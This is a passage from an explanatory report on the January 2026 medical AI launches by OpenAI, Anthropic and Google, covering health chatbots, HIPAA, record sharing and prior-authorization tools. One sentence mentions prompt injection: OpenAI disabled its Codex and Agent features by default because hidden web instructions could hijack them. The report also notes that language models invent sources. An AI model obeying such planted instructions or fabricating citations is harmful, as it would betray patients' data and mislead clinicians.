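# The January 2026 medical AI launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

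## Medical chatbots and the companies' position before January 2026

Between 7 and 13 January 2026, three large American AI companies released products for medicine. On 7 January OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot where people can connect their medical records. The next day it announced OpenAI for Healthcare, a set of products for hospitals and software developers. Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, aimed mainly at hospitals, insurers and health companies. On 13 January Google released two models that developers can download, MedGemma 1.5, which interprets medical text and images, and MedASR, which turns medical dictation into text. No regulator had cleared any of these products as a medical device, the legal category for products meant to diagnose or treat disease.

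### Health questions to general chatbots

People were already asking chatbots about their health before the companies released medical products. The best-known figure, from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), is that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. OpenAI attributed the number to a "de-identified analysis of conversations" but gave no sample size, dates or definition of a health question. Its usage report from the same week, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), gives similar figures. One in four of ChatGPT's 800 million or more regular users sends a prompt about healthcare each week, or at least 200 million people, and more than 40 million do so every day. Healthcare accounts for over 5% of all messages.

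Researchers can make such counts without reading anyone's messages. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper co-written by the economist David Deming, used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to a summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard. The team removed identifying details and had language models sort the messages into categories. OpenAI did not say in January whether it had counted health users in the same way. If it did, the total depends heavily on what the classifier counts as health. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations from four countries in the Global South, used a classifier instructed to include meal plans, training routines and fitness device setup, alongside symptoms and medication. OpenAI's phrase "health and wellness" suggests a similarly broad definition. So the 230 million probably includes a lot of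 people who wanted a recipe or a running plan, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

Independent surveys also found that many Americans use chatbots for health information, though fewer than in OpenAI's own polling. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about two in ten US adults said they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while about 85% said the same of health care providers, PBS reported. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% had used a chatbot for this purpose in the past year. OpenAI's usage report found that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health in the past three months alone. OpenAI's figure is most likely higher because of its sample. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) described the survey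 behind the report as one of ChatGPT users, who would be expected to use AI for their health more than the general public.

The growth in use is less open to dispute. A later poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. By July 2026 OpenAI put its weekly figure at more than 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

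Many of the health questions people ask chatbots concern the health system more than the body. OpenAI counted between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including comparing plans, understanding bills and handling claims. Seven in ten health conversations took place before 8am or after 5pm, when most clinics are closed. Over four weeks in late 2025, about 580,000 messages a week came from places in the United States more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. KFF found that most people who turned to AI wanted a quick answer, while about one in five gave the cost or difficulty of seeing a professional as a major reason.

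OpenAI publicised the case of Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer had refused to pay for a therapy his clinician recommended. He had ChatGPT find trials and case reports and draft a literature review with citations, which he used in an appeal that he won through arbitration. Because OpenAI chose which cases to publicise, this one is not evidence of how often the approach works. Several of the January products were intended to help with this kind of dispute.

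### Providers, payers and records

That quarrel is between providers and payers. A *provider*, such as a hospital, clinic, doctor or pharmacy, delivers care. A *payer* finances it, and may be a private insurer, an employer's health plan or a public programme such as Medicare, which covers people over 65 and some people with disabilities. For many treatments and tests, the provider must get the payer's approval, called *prior authorization*, before the payer will cover them. The provider's staff assemble evidence from the patient's chart, and the payer's staff compare it with their coverage rules. This clerical work is slow and involves a lot of reading, which is why it appeals to companies that sell language models.

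A patient's chart is now almost always an *electronic health record* (EHR), a digital file that the provider keeps. In 2009 only 12% of US hospitals used a certified EHR. Congress then tied Medicare payments to EHR use, and by 2014 the share was 97%, according to KFF's *Charting the Way Forward* (2025). But hospitals bought systems from different vendors, and without a shared format a new doctor may still have to phone or fax for a patient's history.

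The industry settled on *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources*, or FHIR, as its shared format. FHIR sets a standard form for each type of item in a record, such as a prescription or a lab result, so that one company's software can request the item from another company's system and interpret the reply. Federal rules have encouraged its adoption. A 2020 rule requires Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and certain other payers to offer standard data interfaces. A 2024 rule, which takes full effect by January 2027, extends data sharing and requires those payers to streamline and automate parts of prior authorization. KFF noted that the 2020 rule does not cover employer health plans, the largest source of coverage in the country.

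### Why the law on health privacy stops at the app

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical information, applies only to certain holders of that information, though people commonly assume that it protects the information wherever it goes. The *Covered Entities* page of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists three types: health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and healthcare providers that conduct standard transactions electronically. Other organisations have no duties under HIPAA unless they work for one of these.

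A contractor of that sort is a *business associate*. Examples in CMS's *Are You a Covered Entity?* include a firm that processes claims for an insurer and a consultant who reviews a hospital's use of services. Before handing over patient data, the provider or payer must sign a *business associate agreement* (BAA) with the contractor. The agreement defines the contractor's work and requires it to follow HIPAA's rules. The contractor is also directly liable to the government for breaking some of those rules. A hospital that wants its doctors to put patient notes into a chatbot therefore needs a BAA with the company that runs the chatbot.

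Whether HIPAA protects medical records in an app depends on whether the developer is working for the patient or the hospital. If a patient asks her hospital to send her records to an app she chose herself, and the app's developer has no contract with the hospital, the records lose HIPAA's protection once the app receives them, under HHS guidance. The hospital is not responsible for what happens to them afterward, including a breach. It generally cannot refuse to send the records because it distrusts the app, even if the app stores data unencrypted or will share it for research. If the hospital had supplied the same app to its patients, the developer would need a business associate agreement (BAA), and the hospital could be liable for a leak.

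Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices, including breaking its own privacy policy. It has pursued the health apps GoodRx, BetterHelp and Flo Health over such allegations. But patients rely mostly on the company's promises, and on a regulator that usually acts after the data has been shared. KFF also pointed out that some states, including California, give people a right to have their data deleted, while federal law has no equivalent.

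### What each company already had

OpenAI's models had been used in American medicine for some time, mostly inside software that other firms built through its API, the interface that lets developers call a model from their own programs. In its announcement of OpenAI for Healthcare, OpenAI (2026) claimed that thousands of organisations had configured the API for use under HIPAA, with BAAs available to eligible customers. It named Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI, and said such customers' products included software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, and software that books appointments. OpenAI's usage report profiled a family doctor in a Montana town of 8,400 people whose visit notes are drafted by an Oracle product that runs on OpenAI's models. Boston Children's Hospital had its own custom tool.

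OpenAI had also spent about two years working on the medical quality of its models. More than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. OpenAI used their work in both training and HealthBench, its test that scores answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. In the summer of 2025, the company hired Nate Gross, a co-founder of the doctors' network Doximity, to lead its healthcare strategy, and Ashley Alexander, formerly co-head of product at Instagram, to lead its health products (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*).

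Anthropic started with laboratory research. It launched Claude for Life Sciences on 20 October 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*) for researchers, clinical trial coordinators and staff who prepare regulatory submissions. Its main features were *connectors* and *Agent Skills*. Connectors let Claude draw on outside sources, including the lab-notebook platform Benchling, the biomedical literature index PubMed and the genetic analysis tools of 10x Genomics. Agent Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that Claude loads to carry out a task in a fixed way; the first scientific one ran quality checks on single-cell RNA sequencing data.

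Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* also reported that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on questions about laboratory protocols, compared with a human baseline of 0.79. The score is some evidence of Claude's ability as a lab assistant but very little evidence of its ability in patient care. Users included the drug makers Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk. Claude for Life Sciences had no features for patients or for daily hospital care.

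Google had the longest research record of the three companies, but its chatbot, Gemini, had no dedicated health features. Its medical models were for developers. Google released the first MedGemma models in May 2025, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In July it added a 27-billion-parameter version that could also take images. Golden and Pilgrim (2025) explained in *MedGemma* that a hospital or start-up can run an open model on its own machines, so that patient data need not leave the building, retrain it for a particular task, and count on its downloaded copy not to change.

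On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the small model scored 64.4% and the large text model 87.7%. In an evaluation by Google, a radiologist judged 81% of the small model's chest X-ray reports accurate enough to lead to similar care as the original reports. The comparison was unblinded, which could have biased the result in either direction. Under Google's terms, developers should validate and adapt the models before using them, and nobody should use the raw outputs to directly inform diagnosis or treatment.

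Google's most ambitious medical system was AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research chatbot that takes a patient's history and proposes diagnoses. It was not available to buy or download. Its developers trained it partly on simulated consultations in which the model played the roles itself. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared AMIE with primary care physicians, using actors as patients and including specialist physicians among the judges, and found that AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate. The physicians had to use text chat, which they were not used to for consultations, so the test favoured AMIE to an unknown degree. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) presented a version built on Gemini and supervised by physicians. Google's researchers later took AMIE into a working clinic for *A prospective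 clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

### The 2025 pledge on patient records

None of this gave a chatbot easy access to an ordinary person's medical history. Patients had the legal right to send their records to an app, and much of the technical format existed, but few used the services available. Medicare's Blue Button, which lets people share their claims data with outside apps, had attracted fewer than 250,000 users by February 2022, out of tens of millions enrolled in Medicare. Someone treated at three hospitals typically had a separate patient portal and password for each.

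The Trump administration took this up in 2025. On 30 July the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, held a White House event at which more than 60 companies signed up to what it calls the Health Tech Ecosystem. CMS's *White House, Tech Leaders Commit to Create Patient-Centric Healthcare Ecosystem* (2025) breaks the commitments down by role:

| Who signed | What they promised |
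|---|---|
| 21 data networks | To meet CMS's criteria for exchanging records and become "CMS Aligned Networks" |
| 11 health systems or providers | To take part and support patients' use |
| 7 EHR vendors | To help the data move and replace paper intake forms |
| 30 companies | To build apps that put the records to use |

Under the CMS Health Tech Ecosystem initiative, a patient would prove her identity once, with a secure digital credential, and an app of her choice would then retrieve her records from the networks without a separate login for every hospital. The initiative covered three groups of apps: those that help manage diabetes and obesity, those that replace paper forms in the waiting room, and conversational AI. Signatories in the third group promised assistants that would use a patient's records with her consent, "clearly distinguish educational content from clinical guidance",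 and send people to a professional when needed. CMS's *Patient Facing Apps* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft AI and UnitedHealth Group, one of the country's largest insurers, among the early adopters. Anthropic offered its Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI systems to outside data, to connect record systems that cannot exchange data directly. Fierce Healthcare's *White House and CMS to launch Health Tech Ecosystem Initiative* reports that other large insurers, including CVS Health, Elevance Health and Humana, joined the wider initiative, as did the record-sharing company b.well.

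The pledge is not binding. KFF observed that many of the same companies had made similar promises before, and that the new elements were the specific target apps and the presence of AI companies. CMS's criteria apply only within its aligned networks, so they do not govern what a chatbot company does with a record after receiving it.

Amy Gleason, a strategic adviser to CMS, linked the January launches directly to the pledge. "They committed in July to do this," she told Fierce Healthcare in January, adding that OpenAI and Anthropic were a little ahead of the 31 March deadline. But OpenAI had been working on health for about two years by then, and it connected to records through b.well, with which Google had also announced a partnership in October 2025. The pledge probably did more to advance the systems for sharing records than to persuade the companies to build their products. Those systems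 were still unfinished, and Gleason warned that early users might not get all of their records right away.

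## 7 and 8 January: OpenAI's products for patients and for hospitals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for patients on 7 January and OpenAI for Healthcare for hospitals the next day. The second launch includes a workspace for hospital staff called ChatGPT for Healthcare, which is easy to confuse with ChatGPT Health. Someone who joins ChatGPT Health deals with OpenAI directly, so HIPAA does not apply and OpenAI offers no business associate agreement (BAA). A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare can sign a BAA, and HIPAA then covers the patient data its staff enter.

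### Who could use ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health was a separate space inside the chatbot, with its own entry in the sidebar. If a user asked a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving the conversation there. In January, OpenAI let in only "a small group of early users" and asked everyone else to join a waitlist. It planned to open the space to all users on the web and on iPhones "in the coming weeks", but the wider release didn't come until 23 July, when OpenAI relaunched the product only for adults in the United States.

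Nate Gross, OpenAI's head of health, still called the product "waitlist only" the week after the launch, in a talk published as OpenAI's *Using AI to Navigate Health* (2026). He said the size of the waitlist was probably the first sign of success. It did show interest, but the limited access also means that most of the praise and alarm in January concerned a product that hardly anyone had tried.

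Users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans were eligible for ChatGPT Health unless they lived in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed the exclusion to local regulations that require extra compliance measures. Only users over 18 with healthcare providers in the United States could connect their medical records. An eligible user in Canada could still upload a blood test as a file or share health data from an iPhone.

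### From a patient portal to an answer about cholesterol

An American user who has come off the waitlist can connect her medical records to Health to find out, for example, whether her cholesterol is improving. OpenAI gets the records through b.well, a Baltimore company. According to b.well (2026), its network reaches more than 2.2 million healthcare providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources. The network uses FHIR, the shared format for items in a medical record.

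The user then signs in to the patient portal of each provider she wants to link. In January this meant she had to remember everywhere she had been treated and have the passwords. The 2025 pledge on patient records is supposed to remove the need for this. Kristen Valdes, b.well's chief executive, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records* that b.well would use biometric identity checks by the company CLEAR once the pledge's networks went live.

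Next, b.well's software turns the records it has collected into a form a language model can use. Its 13-step process, which the company calls the Data Refinery, cleans, reconciles, standardises and summarises the data. It also "embeds" the data, which means turning text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages related to a question. Raw records need this work because two hospitals may give the same blood test different names, and a drug that three doctors have noted may appear three times. But reconciling and summarising both involve deciding what to keep, and ChatGPT would have no obvious way to spot a mistake made at this stage. The quality of its answers therefore depends partly on b.well's software.

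In *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT*, Imran Qureshi, b.well's chief technology officer, listed lab and imaging reports, diagnoses, medications, immunisations, clinical notes, hospital discharge summaries and care plans among the data that ChatGPT Health could read. OpenAI warned in its help article, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, that the data could include "anything that's in your record" and advised people to connect only if they were comfortable with that. Someone who links a hospital to share her cholesterol results may also share a psychiatric note from ten years ago.

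Apple Health stores the iPhone's data on movement, sleep and activity. Users had finer control over this data because the phone's permissions let them choose which categories to share. The first sync could take from minutes to a few hours, and OpenAI advised people to keep the app open if the sync got stuck.

Six other apps were available at launch. Function offered insights from lab tests, and MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers helped with food. Peloton suggested workouts, AllTrails suggested hikes, and Instacart turned a meal plan into a shopping list. All were off by default, and users who had already linked one to ordinary ChatGPT had to give permission again in Health. OpenAI said it put these apps through an additional security review and let them collect only the minimum data needed.

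Information also went from Health to the apps. Once a user turned an app on, it could receive relevant details from her health conversation and, if memory was on, from what ChatGPT remembered about her. It might also get her IP address, device type, language settings and approximate location. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, since Instacart needs a shopping list to fill an order, but a low-salt, low-sugar list is a fairly good clue to a diagnosis.

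Once her records are connected, the user types "How's my cholesterol trending?", one of OpenAI's examples. She does not need to attach anything, because ChatGPT can refer to connected data automatically when they are relevant. The data that b.well's software prepares include clinical notes and trends in lab results and vital signs, so the model can compare results from different dates and explain them in ordinary language. It can also cite the records it used. She might then ask for a list of questions to take to her doctor. Gross suggested that people with recent lab data could also photograph a restaurant menu and ask what to order.

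The weak point is missing data. If one of her cholesterol tests is in a portal she forgot to link, or a different clinic prescribed the statin that lowered her cholesterol, ChatGPT could describe a clear trend and leave out the most important fact about it. OpenAI advised users who saw no records to sign in again, link more portals, or wait for the sync to finish. That advice helps much less when someone gets 80% of her records and has no reason to suspect that the rest exist.

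### The one-way rule for memory

ChatGPT can save facts from conversations and refer back to earlier chats, which is convenient but can bring up a medical problem in an unrelated conversation. OpenAI's answer was to let information pass in one direction only. Health could draw on a user's ordinary chats, for example to learn about a recent move or a change in lifestyle, but chats outside Health were not supposed to use the conversations, files or memories inside it.

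If a user mentions in an ordinary chat that she has taken up running, Health can take that into account when she asks about her resting heart rate. But if she tells Health that she is pregnant, ChatGPT should not bring it up when she later asks elsewhere for holiday ideas. The drawback is that a user who asks for a recipe in an ordinary chat gets one that ignores the kidney diet she discussed in Health the day before, unless she mentions it again. OpenAI evidently thought people's trust was worth this inconvenience, and some heavy users had wanted a separate space anyway. Axios reported that Yana Welinder, head of AI at the software company Amplitude, had complained to her followers that her health questions were in the same place as everything else she used ChatGPT for.

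Users could view and delete the memories saved in Health. They could also write custom instructions that applied only in Health, such as a request not to mention a sensitive subject.

The rule limited what ChatGPT could recall, not who could see a conversation. Health chats still appeared in the user's general chat history, where anyone holding the user's unlocked phone could find them. Users could also share health conversations, though Health did not support group chats. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted the separation to be "airtight", given OpenAI's interest in advertising. OpenAI eventually dropped the separation. Under the version of its *Health Privacy Notice* dated 19 November 2026, conversations that use connected records can create memories for future chats and, depending on the user's settings, help improve OpenAI's models.

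### Promises on encryption, training and deletion

OpenAI already encrypted all ChatGPT conversations and files, in storage and as they travelled across the internet. For Health it promised an additional layer of "purpose-built encryption and isolation", without explaining in the announcement how this worked. Users could also turn on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. These measures make theft harder, but Axios pointed out that a court could still order OpenAI to hand over health conversations.

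OpenAI said that it did not use Health conversations to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products. In the help article, it made the same promise about files and memories. In its answer about HIPAA, however, it wrote that it did not train on personal health data "by default", which leaves room for exceptions. The company also said that it showed no advertisements in Health, did not use health information for advertising elsewhere, and did not sell users' information.

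Deletion was more complicated than it looked, because the same fact could sit in several places at once. OpenAI's help article described separate controls for each:

| What the user did | What it removed | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a Health chat | That conversation | Connected records and app data; saved memories |
| Deleted a Health memory | That memory | The conversation it came from |
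| Disconnected medical records | Health's access from then on, and b.well's copy of the records | Details already mentioned in chats or memories |
| Disconnected another app | The app's access from then on and, for certain apps, the imported data | Details already mentioned in chats or memories |

For ChatGPT as a whole, OpenAI said users could have chats deleted from its systems within 30 days. A user who wanted to remove all trace of her cholesterol results had to disconnect the hospital, delete every conversation that mentioned them, and check ChatGPT's memories. Someone who only disconnected the hospital might well think the results were gone.

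Rajiv Leventhal, a healthcare analyst at the research firm Emarketer, thought the product's success would depend on whether people were willing to share this much. He saw the launch as OpenAI's shift from offering health information to encouraging people to upload sensitive records. He told Fierce Healthcare that Apple and others had tried to link records to consumer apps before, but had largely stalled because of scattered data and privacy concerns. OpenAI's advantage was the size of its existing audience.

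### "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health would support medical care, not replace it, and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." It suggested that people use the product to ask about recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan their diet and exercise, or compare insurance options based on the care they tended to need. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, who had used ChatGPT throughout her treatment for breast cancer, also said that the product was not meant to provide diagnoses or replace clinicians. She added that it focused on physical health and would direct people elsewhere for emotional support.

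The distinction is hard to maintain in conversation, because explaining an abnormal blood test usually means mentioning the conditions that can cause it. Despite the disclaimer, OpenAI was also describing triage when it said that physicians had helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician.

OpenAI's launch story came from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, Goldman reported. She told reporters that she had developed an infection the previous year while in hospital with a kidney stone. A resident, a doctor still in training, prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it with ChatGPT, which had her medical history, and it flagged that the drug could reactivate a life-threatening infection she had suffered years before. She said the resident was relieved that she had spoken up, and explained that residents had only a few minutes per patient and that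 the records made such risks hard to see.

The story makes a strong case for putting a whole medical history in one place, but it also describes a chatbot checking a treatment decision. OpenAI could fairly reply that Simo took the warning to a doctor, who made the decision. Even so, a listener would probably think the product was meant for more than meal plans. The disclaimer also matters legally, because US law defines a medical device partly by what its maker intends it to do.

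### A workspace for hospital staff

OpenAI's pitch to hospitals the next day rested on the fact that their staff already used ChatGPT. Citing the American Medical Association, it said physicians' use of AI had nearly doubled in a year, and that many clinicians relied on their own tools because their employers were slow to provide any. Gross argued that pretending clinicians weren't using AI "just creates administrative and IT risk". A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a personal account creates a privacy problem for the hospital. ChatGPT for Healthcare was meant to move that activity into a workspace the hospital controlled.

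ChatGPT for Healthcare's main addition for clinicians was a search of medical evidence. It drew on millions of peer-reviewed studies, public health guidance and clinical guidelines, and gave the title, journal and date of its sources so that doctors could check them. Citations help only if the sources exist and support the answer, and language models have a history of inventing sources. OpenAI did not say in its press release whether it had built guardrails against this, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare, a gen AI workspace*.

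Hospitals differ in how they treat the same condition, so doctors need more than published evidence. The workspace could connect to Microsoft SharePoint, where many organisations keep their documents, and take account of a hospital's approved policies and care pathways (its standard plans for treating particular conditions). Staff could also share templates for discharge summaries, patient instructions, clinical letters and prior authorization requests. A doctor might ask for the evidence on a treatment, compare it with the hospital's policy, and then have ChatGPT draft the letter to the insurer.

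Administrators could manage accounts centrally and give different permissions to clinicians, researchers and office staff. The hospital could also log activity, hold its own encryption keys and, in some cases, choose where OpenAI stored its data. OpenAI promised not to train its models on anything staff shared in the workspace.

*ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), which OpenAI posted on the day of the launch, also lists features that were switched off by default. Web searches used OpenAI's internal index instead of the live internet. The standard set of features excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and Agent, which can browse websites and take actions in other systems. OpenAI warned that both were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack the AI. A hospital could turn them on, but only for work that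 involved no patient data. These restrictions were sensible, but they left hospital staff with a more limited ChatGPT than many of them had at home.

The November 2024 version of OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum already included a BAA, along with duties for the customer. Hospitals had to test the service for accuracy in their own use cases, allow only properly trained and licensed people to use it for healthcare work, and avoid presenting its output as the work of a human. OpenAI accepted no responsibility for any diagnosis or treatment, and capped its total liability under the addendum at the greater of $1 million or three times the customer's payments over the previous year. For a large hospital group, $1 million would cover little of the cost of a serious data breach.

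OpenAI offered developers similar terms. They could use its latest models, including GPT-5.2, to build tools that summarise patient charts, coordinate care teams or manage discharges. To process patient data, they needed a signed BAA and an account with one of two special settings, according to a notice OpenAI (2026) posted the same day. Under one of these settings, Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not save customers' content.

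### A table of possible diagnoses

One picture in OpenAI's 8 January announcement showed a neurologist asking ChatGPT about a patient whose thinking had declined after a stroke. ChatGPT responded with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms, in a table that gave the likelihood of each condition and links to sources.

The day before, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis. The two statements are compatible because they concern different products and users. A neurologist can judge whether a suggested diagnosis makes sense and order a scan to check it, while most patients can do neither. OpenAI stressed that clinicians would "stay in charge", but it also said that cited evidence would help patients get the right diagnosis and treatment sooner, so diagnosis was part of the hospital product's appeal.

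OpenAI was more cautious in its contract. Under the 2024 addendum, it did not intend customers to use its services "in a manner that constitutes a medical device". By mid-2026 OpenAI's *Service terms* also told professionals to verify the output of ChatGPT for Healthcare and not to rely on it primarily or solely when making decisions about a patient. The terms prohibited using it to analyse medical images, heart tracings or genetic sequences. Even if such wording can keep a product outside the law on medical devices, a busy doctor may still rely on a ranked table.

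### The models and the first hospitals

GPT-5.2 models powered all the products in OpenAI for Healthcare. OpenAI reported that they outperformed its earlier models and competitors' models on HealthBench, and outperformed human baselines in every healthcare role on GDPval, its test of tasks from real occupations. It also cited a study with Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, as early evidence from real patient care. Before the launch, physicians spent five months trying to provoke bad answers from ChatGPT for Healthcare. Gross put the number of testing rounds at more than nine.

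Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Fierce Healthcare that even the work of OpenAI's 260 physician reviewers "may not be nearly sufficient" to catch the range of gross and subtle errors that AI can make. His company sells a competing tool that answers only from its own expert-written material, so he had a commercial reason to say this. His point is still fair, because rare errors are the hardest to find in testing, and a product used across large hospital groups will eventually make them.

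OpenAI named eight organisations that were already rolling out the workspace. HCA Healthcare, Baylor Scott & White Health and AdventHealth are large hospital networks. Stanford Medicine Children's Health and Boston Children's Hospital treat children, and Memorial Sloan Kettering specialises in cancer. The other two are Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and the University of California, San Francisco. Gross described the group as a balance of care settings.

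OpenAI named the hospitals, but The Decoder's *OpenAI launches healthcare product line, signs up major US hospitals* noted that the company did not specify how extensively they were using the products. "Rolling out" could mean use by thousands of doctors or a trial in one department.

John Brownstein, chief innovation officer at Boston Children's, said that ChatGPT for Healthcare offered a way to extend across the hospital the work begun with its custom tool. In an undated profile of the hospital, OpenAI said that more than a third of the hospital's employees used AI in their daily work. That figure includes research and administration, so it does not show how many doctors were using AI to treat patients.

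### Two products with no link between them

Within two days OpenAI had launched products for both patients and hospitals. A hospital doctor could draft a discharge summary with ChatGPT for Healthcare, and the patient could then ask ChatGPT Health what it meant. But the two products did not work together. When someone at the January talk asked how hospitals could integrate ChatGPT Health with their own processes, Gross replied that it had so far focused on patients. He said that over the coming year OpenAI would think about how to help patients go from a chat to a next step with the health system that already treats them.

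ChatGPT Health launched with a connection to patients' medical records, but OpenAI announced no such connection for hospitals. DHInsights' *OpenAI launches HIPAA-compliant healthcare tools, APIs for hospitals* (2026) warned that staff might save less time than they hoped if they had to copy and paste each patient's data. Makers of electronic health records were also adding similar AI features to their own software, which already held the data.

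Gross said the technology was available and OpenAI wanted to work out with hospitals where it would be most useful. He imagined a doctor talking through her list of patients on the drive to work, or getting a summary of scattered records for a patient referred from far away. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, hospitals could link the workspace to Epic, a widely used record system. The link was read-only, so staff could ask about a chart but could not have ChatGPT change it.

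OpenAI gave insurers much less attention. Its template for prior authorization helped hospitals write their requests, but the company announced no tool for the insurers' staff who review them.

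## 11 January: Anthropic's tools for providers, payers and administration

Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, timed for the start of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco. It aimed the launch at insurers as much as at hospitals. Most of the package concerned paperwork, such as prior authorization, billing codes and appeals against refused claims. A smaller part let individual subscribers connect their medical records.

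"These are not new models or even new products," Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said of the launch in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*. He described it as a set of connectors between the existing Claude and the tools that healthcare workers already use. Anthropic also began to call its products for organisations "HIPAA-ready", meaning that a hospital or insurer could use them with patient data. The phrase is Anthropic's own and not an official certification.

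Anthropic made the new healthcare tools available on both its individual and business plans. An insurer's employee could therefore install them on a personal account, but that would not make it lawful to put a patient's file there.

### The four databases

The CMS Coverage Database contains Medicare's rules on what it will pay for. A *National Coverage Determination* applies across the country. Medicare also hires private contractors to process claims region by region, and a contractor can issue a *Local Coverage Determination* that applies only in its own area. Medicare may therefore cover a treatment under different conditions in Texas and California. With the connector, a hospital clerk can ask Claude whether Medicare covers a PET scan and get the text of the rule, the diagnoses it covers and the name of the contractor for her state. She can also ask which rules have changed recently.

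According to *CMS Coverage Connector*, the documentation from deepsense.ai, which hosts the connector, it covers only Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' visits, outpatient care, laboratory tests and medical equipment. It excludes inpatient hospital care, drugs that patients take at home, Medicaid, private insurance and Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run.

The second connector is for the International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision (ICD-10), which gives every diagnosis a code. A US extension does the same for hospital procedures. Hospitals put these codes on their claims, and an insurer can refuse payment because of a wrong one. With Anthropic's *ICD-10 Codes* connector, Claude can search for a code by number or description and check that it is valid, but it cannot tell from the code whether the patient has the disease.

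The third is for the National Provider Identifier (NPI) Registry. An NPI is a ten-digit number that identifies a doctor, clinic or other healthcare provider. The registry lists each provider's specialty, addresses and state licence numbers, and insurers use it to check who sent a request and to keep their directories current. Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude* notes that the registry includes information that providers report about themselves. A match is good evidence that the number belongs to a particular doctor but weaker evidence that her licence is still valid.

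Claude's laboratory users already had access to PubMed. Healthcare organisations could now also search its more than 35 million entries, for instance to find studies that support an appeal.

None of these databases contains patients' records, so a hospital or insurer has to upload them itself or build its own link to the system that holds them.

### What is inside a skill

Anthropic also added two Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, a feature it had introduced the previous October. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills*, Claude looks through the available skills as it works and, when one fits the task, loads only the files it needs. A skill does not retrain the model. Much of it is in ordinary English, so a customer's staff can read and change the instructions.

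The FHIR skill is for programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *How to use the FHIR developer agent skill with Claude Code* lists what the skill contains: the structure of each type of FHIR record, the fields a record must include, the standard vocabularies for lab tests, diagnoses and drugs, and common ways to request and check data. A programmer could use the skill to write software that fetches blood test results from a hospital's system, but it does not include a ready-made connection to one.

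Anthropic wrote the prior authorization skill for the clinical staff at insurers who review requests from hospitals and doctors. It called the skill a sample that customers should adapt to their own policies. The skill aims to cut review time from 30–60 minutes to under five, according to the main instruction file of Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill*.

### One request from start to finish

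The following illustration is based partly on the sample files Anthropic supplies with the skill, which describe a patient who needs a lung biopsy. The scan findings and first criterion come from Anthropic's material. The second criterion and the missing blood test are invented to show what happens when a record is incomplete.

A scan has found a 1.2 cm nodule in the patient's right lung. Her doctor wants a biopsy to check for cancer, and the hospital asks her insurer to approve it. A reviewer at the insurer gives Claude the request form, clinical notes, scan reports and lab results. Claude looks up the doctor's NPI in the registry, then checks the diagnosis codes against ICD-10. The separate codes for billing procedures had no connector, so Claude looks them up on CMS's website. A mistyped digit at this stage delays the request, but the hospital can easily correct it.

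Claude next searches the coverage database for a rule on lung biopsies in the patient's state. The most serious mistake could happen here, because Claude may give the insurer's reviewer an assessment based on a rule that isn't the insurer's. The skill is intended for Medicare Advantage, commercial and Medicaid plans, but the connector holds none of their own policies. Anthropic warns in the README of the *Prior Authorization Review Skill* that such policies may differ and "were not applied". An insurer can add its own rules to the skill.

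If the search finds nothing, Claude warns the reviewer that the service may not typically be covered, although the lack of a matching Part B rule is poor evidence that a private plan won't cover it. The reviewer can then stop or have Claude continue with a general review of whether the biopsy is medically necessary.

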